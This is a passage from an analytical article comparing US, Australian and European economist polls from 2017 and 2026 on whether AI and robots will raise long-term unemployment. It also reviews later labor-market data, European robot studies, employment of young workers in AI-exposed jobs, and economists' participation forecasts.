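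| A: agree | 43% | – | 18% |
| A: uncertain | 32% | Nearly a quarter | 24% |
| A: disagree | 24% | – | 58% |
| A: median vote | Uncertain | Uncertain | Disagree |
| B: agree | 89% | A majority | 75% |
| B: uncertain | 11% | – | 12.5% |
| B: disagree | 0% | – | 12.5% |
| B: median vote | Agree | Agree | Agree |

The gap on Question A is unlikely to be due to chance. If the 70 US and Australian votes were divided at random into groups of 37 and 33, a gap this large in the share disagreeing would appear less than once in 100 tries. Even if all five US panelists who had no opinion or did not answer had disagreed, the US share would have risen only to 33 percent. Neither panel is a random sample, though, so the calculation can't show whether US and Australian economists in general differ.

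Unlike the all-academic US panel, ESA's includes people such as Saul Eslake, Michael Knox and Julie Toth, who have worked mainly as economists in business. All three disagreed with Question A. Without them, the Australian share disagreeing would still be 53 percent, more than twice the US figure.

Borland suggested that more US economists had given weight to the condition about institutions and training. The Australian comments are consistent with this. Dixon and John Quiggin both called the condition crucial and agreed with Question A. Eslake disagreed with the question and said he had not read the part about training too narrowly. Gigi Foster, however, expected no huge rise in long-term unemployment "even if the government does nothing to help". Too few people on either panel discussed the condition to show how much of the gap it explains.

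Borland also suggested that Australians were more hopeful because they had not recently lived through anything like the Great Recession. Europe had, and its panel's median answer matched the US panel's. This fits his suggestion but is weak evidence, because the European votes could have leaned either way and several of the panelists worked at US universities.

The change of country probably matters too. A large rise in long-term unemployment in a few big countries could make the original statement true, so an economist could consistently agree with it and disagree with the Australian version. James Morley was the only one of the 19 opponents to give a reason specific to Australia. He wrote that most of the Australian workers whom AI might displace live in "large dynamic cities", not in an equivalent of the US rust belt. The others' arguments about spinning jennies and blacksmiths would apply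 just as well to the United States.

On Question B, the gap between 89 and 75 percent could be due to chance, because dealing out the votes at random would produce one at least as large about one time in five. The new wording could still have made some Australians more cautious. When a US company sells software in Australia, its profits count among the benefits to advanced countries, but Australia can use them to compensate its workers only if it manages to tax them. Lisa Cameron, who voted "uncertain", doubted that governments could collect enough from the owners of capital to pay the people who lose, though she did not mention foreign owners.

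## Later polls and the labor market since 2017

In May 2026, the US panel considered a new statement, that AI will substantially raise unemployment rates in advanced countries within ten years, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026). Far fewer economists agreed than in 2017, and most were uncertain. The 2026 shares below come from the Clark Center's *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?*.

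| Weighted by confidence | Question A, 2017 | AI and unemployment rates, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agree or strongly agree | 43% | 9% |
| Uncertain | 31% | About 66% |
| Disagree or strongly disagree | 26% | 25% |

The share who disagreed hardly moved, so nearly all the lost agreement became uncertainty. Some of that shift probably comes from the wording.

### A harder statement to agree with

Unlike Question A in 2017, the 2026 statement does not mention robots or hold labor institutions and job training fixed. An economist who thinks retraining could prevent most of the harm had to ignore it in 2017 but could take it into account in 2026. The 2026 statement also uses "will" where Question A used "likely", so someone who sees a 60 percent chance of a large rise could reasonably agree with the old wording and be uncertain about the new one.

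The ten-year limit excludes harm that arrives later, but it also means an economist can no longer disagree just because employment recovers in the long run.

Replacing the number of long-term unemployed with the unemployment rate matters too. Suppose a labor force of 100 million includes 4 million unemployed people, 1 million of whom have been unemployed for more than a year. If AI adds 500,000 long-term unemployed, their number rises by half, which most people would call substantial, but the unemployment rate only rises from 4 to 4.5 percent. Conversely, if AI makes people change jobs more often and each change leaves them unemployed for three months, the unemployment rate rises but long-term unemployment doesn't.

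### The economists who took part in both polls

Changes in the panel's membership do not explain the fall in agreement. Of the 42 economists whom the Clark Center Forum lists for 2017, 33 were still on the panel in 2026, and 12 others had joined. The only two who had voted "strongly" on Question A, Abhijit Banerjee and William Nordhaus, skipped the 2026 poll. Of the 28 economists who took a position in 2017 and did not skip the 2026 poll, 13 had agreed with Question A, 10 had been uncertain and 5 had disagreed, so they had leaned slightly more toward agreement than the full panel.

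At most 41 economists voted in 2026. If they were all equally confident, the 9 percent who agreed would be fewer than four people. For all 13 former supporters to have agreed again, they would have had to be about a fifth as confident as the other voters, so many of them almost certainly answered the new statement differently.

Their comments in the Clark Center poll suggest that some had not changed their minds much. Oliver Hart agreed with Question A in 2017 but allowed that the rise might not last. In 2026 he expected "substantial dislocation" but thought people would find other jobs. Larry Samuelson, who also agreed in 2017, expected AI to eliminate many types of jobs and open up many new ones, as earlier technologies had. Anil Kashyap was the only commenter to cite recent events, writing with "low conviction" that a rise "does not seem to be happening".

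Six of the 15 economists who commented on the unemployment statement pointed to another kind of harm. James Stock of Harvard thought workers whose skills became obsolete were more likely to leave the labor force, as Robert Shimer had argued in 2017. Kenneth Judd expected large wage losses and early retirements, and Richard Schmalensee thought there could be a lot of underemployment. José Scheinkman said technology's effect on unemployment may differ by country. When demand for a group of workers falls, he argued, employers can keep them on at lower pay if wages are flexible, but lay people off if minimum wages or union contracts prevent a pay cut.

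The panel was more willing to predict lower pay. Weighted by confidence, 51 percent agreed that AI would reduce the earnings potential of substantial numbers of high-skilled workers within ten years, and 13 percent disagreed. Daron Acemoglu was uncertain because he saw little evidence outside coding. He also thought that displaced high-skilled workers might adapt better and take jobs from low-skilled workers, leaving those workers unemployed instead.

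Sixty-nine percent agreed with a third statement, that AI would make the returns to education substantially more uncertain. That uncertainty would make it harder to rely on retraining to keep long-term unemployment down, because a training program has to teach skills that employers will still want when the course ends.

The European panel also voted in a Clark Center poll on how AI would affect growth and unemployment in the United States and Western Europe over ten years. Several members were more confident about productivity than about jobs. Olivier Blanchard of the Peterson Institute thought productivity growth was more likely than not to rise by at least half a percentage point, but on unemployment he wrote "we really do not know". Ricardo Reis of LSE also expected faster productivity growth, and saw little in theory or data to suggest that it raises unemployment. Elias Papaioannou of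 London Business School was unsure about unemployment but firmly expected participation to fall.

Jean-Pierre Danthine thought unemployment would depend on whether governments could tax the higher incomes of workers who benefit from AI and use the money to create semi-public jobs, which aging societies need. That would compensate displaced workers with jobs instead of transfers. The plan depends on there being enough income to tax, which is close to the subject of Question B. When the US panel voted on the same growth statement in a Clark Center poll, Stock said his answer was about national income including corporate profits, and he was less confident that personal income would rise.

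### Unemployment figures since 2017

Holy Cross Magazine's *How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?* reports a US unemployment rate of 4.1 percent for July 2026, about the same as when the economists voted in 2017. According to EY's *European Economic Outlook*, euro area unemployment was close to its historical low in the first half of 2026, although it was edging up in Germany. Barichella (2026) finds no significant rise in unemployment in the EU, the United States or China since 2022 and attributes the small changes mainly to the post-pandemic recovery, wars and trade tensions. But Barichella expects AI agents to threaten many office jobs from about 2028.

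These rates count all unemployed people, regardless of how long they have been looking for work. A rate of 4.1 percent means that 41 of every 1,000 people in the labor force are unemployed, whether eight or 16 of them have been looking for more than six months. Low overall unemployment makes a huge increase in long-term unemployment unlikely, but a moderate increase could still occur while the overall rate stays low.

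The US labor force participation rate fell slightly, from 62.6 percent in January 2025 to 62 percent in February 2026, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). The workforce was still shrinking in July. An aging population would have lowered participation even without AI.

A full record of long-term unemployment would not settle Question A either, because institutions did not stay fixed, as the question assumes. During the pandemic, governments extended unemployment benefits and paid firms to keep workers on. US labor force participation fell from 63.3 to 60.1 percent between February and April 2020. That two-month drop was larger than most forecasts of AI's effect over several years, and it makes any effect of robots impossible to see in those figures.

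Even in calmer years, official statistics record only total long-term unemployment, while the statement is about the part that technology adds. If automation put 300,000 more people into long-term unemployment while retirements and strong demand removed 400,000, the official count would fall by 100,000 despite the increase from automation. The statement also has no deadline, so an economist who agreed with it in 2017 can always say that the increase has yet to come.

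### Robots and jobs in European industries

Studies that compare industries, firms or groups of workers come closer to measuring the effect of technology. In *Robots, ICT and employment*, Bosone, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) compared industries in 20 EU countries between 1995 and 2020. For 301 country-industry pairs, they related employment growth to the increase in robots per 100 workers, allowing the relationship to depend on whether the industry had any robots in 1995 and how much it invested in information and communication technology (ICT). The table gives the change in annual employment growth associated with a large increase in robots (one standard deviation).

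| | Low ICT investment | High ICT investment |
|---|---|---|
| No robots in 1995 | About +0.2 points | +0.4 points |
| Some robots in 1995 | +0.8 points | −0.4 points |

Increases in robot use were associated with job losses only in industries that already had robots and invested heavily in ICT. A loss of 0.4 percentage points a year would leave employment about 10 percent lower after 25 years. Bosone and colleagues suggest that an industry's first robots may require extra staff and training, while later ones can more easily replace people in a workforce that already knows the technology.

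One standard deviation is about seven robots per 100 workers, but the median industry added only 0.18 and nine in ten added less than four, so the typical effect is much smaller than the effects in the table. More than three-quarters of the pairs had no robots in 1995, so the bottom row depends on fewer than 80 observations. The results are also correlations. An industry may buy robots because its sales are growing, which would make robots look better for jobs than they are. Acemoglu and Restrepo's study of the United States is better designed to guard against this. Still, the European study makes it less surprising that research on robots has found job losses in some places and gains in others.

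### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

The clearest sign of job losses from AI is among people at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in 2025 that, after generative AI spread, employment of US workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI relative to less exposed ones, as Karger and colleagues report. Older workers saw little effect. The relative fall could reflect, for instance, a 9 percent fall in the exposed occupations and 5 percent growth in the others, so it does not mean that 13 percent of the jobs disappeared.

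Humlum and Vestergaard found similar declines among young workers in Denmark, but the declines were not strongly linked to whether a worker's firm had adopted generative AI. This is a serious problem for the view that AI caused the declines, because if AI were replacing junior staff, the firms that use it should be cutting the most. AI could still be responsible if firms stopped hiring because they expected to need fewer juniors later, or if they lost business to competitors that use AI, but the Danish results do not directly support either explanation.

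Many economists blame high interest rates for rising graduate unemployment, according to Semafor's *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (2026). High rates could also explain why older workers were spared, because a firm that needs to save money usually stops hiring before it dismisses experienced staff. They are a weaker explanation for why the decline was concentrated in occupations exposed to AI, unless those occupations are also unusually sensitive to interest rates.

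Wages are not much help in choosing between these explanations. Davis found in 2026 that employment in the most exposed sectors had lagged behind the rest of the US economy since late 2022, but that wages there had not fallen. Average pay can hold up because there are fewer junior workers. A firm with five juniors at $50,000 and five seniors at $100,000 has an average salary of $75,000. If it loses two juniors, the average rises to $81,250 without anyone getting a raise.

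Studies of whole economies have so far found little effect of AI on employment. Gimbel and colleagues, whose work Karger and colleagues also summarize, found that the mix of US occupations had stayed broadly stable. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared industries in Europe and the United States and found faster productivity growth where more workers had adopted AI, but no clear link with employment. A study of more than 12,000 European firms, reported in OODA Loop's *How AI is affecting productivity and jobs in Europe*, estimated that adopting AI raised labor productivity by 4 percent on average without reducing employment in the short run. Hyperight's *AI Adoption in Europe Linked to Job Creation Rather Than Displacement* reports that in a European Central Bank survey of 5,000 firms in late 2025, firms that used AI intensively were more likely to be expanding their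 staff. This is weak evidence that AI creates jobs, because successful firms are likely both to hire and to invest in new technology.

These findings are compatible with job losses among young workers. If workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations made up 1 percent of all employment, a 13 percent fall in their employment would remove only 0.13 percent of all jobs, too few to notice in national figures. How far such losses raise long-term unemployment depends on what people do when they are not hired. Some will search for a year, while others will take a different job or go back to school, and a count of jobs in exposed occupations does not measure how many do each.

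### Forecasts of participation

Karger and colleagues avoided much of the vagueness of the Chicago polls by asking for numbers. Between October 2025 and February 2026, before most of the AI progress of 2026, 69 economists forecast US labor force participation under three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. On average, the economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39, 47 and 14 percent.

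| Median forecast of US participation | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 61.5% | 59.2% |
| No scenario assumed | 61.0% | 58.3% |
| Rapid progress | 59.3% | 55.0% |

Forecasters expected labor force participation to be lowest under rapid AI progress and highest under slow progress. By 2050 the gap between these two scenarios is 4.2 percentage points, or about 11 million people in a population of about 270 million aged 16 and over. Karger and colleagues round this to 10 million lost jobs. The slow scenario also includes capable AI, so the gap measures the effect of faster progress, not the whole effect of AI.

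The economists expected much less change in unemployment. Their median forecast for 2050 was 5 percent of the labor force with no scenario assumed and 6 percent under rapid progress. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years. Together, the economists' median forecasts for participation and unemployment imply that rapid progress would lower the employed share of the population by about 3.7 points. About 3.3 of those points would be people outside the labor force rather than unemployed. The split is approximate because the unemployment forecasts are rounded, but the pattern is much like the one Shimer predicted in 2017.

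The forecasts also bear on Question A's condition that training stay fixed. The economists expected a retraining program to raise participation by one point by 2030 under rapid progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. That is nearly half the 2.2-point gap between slow and rapid progress in that year, so holding training fixed considerably affects the answer. Almost 72 percent of the economists supported such a program, but they gave it only a 10 percent chance of adoption, which is close to Angus Deaton's reason for agreeing with Question A in 2017. They expected a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, to lower participation by two points, much as Shimer had warned about compensation.

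The median forecasts don't show how uncertain the economists were. Under rapid progress, their typical 80 percent range for participation in 2050 ran from 45.5 to 61 percent. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes forecasts for the US Congress, projects about 62 percent. Even the economists' forecast for slow progress is three points lower than that, so either they expected AI to affect participation substantially in every scenario or they were more pessimistic than the office about aging and other trends.

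The survey took about eight hours, and few of the invited economists completed it. Participants were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers weighted the responses to correct for this. Only two came from the group of well-known economists that included the Chicago panel, so the forecasts are best read as the views of a different set of economists, most of them specialists in growth and technology. The participants disagreed more about how highly capable AI would affect the economy than about how soon it would arrive.
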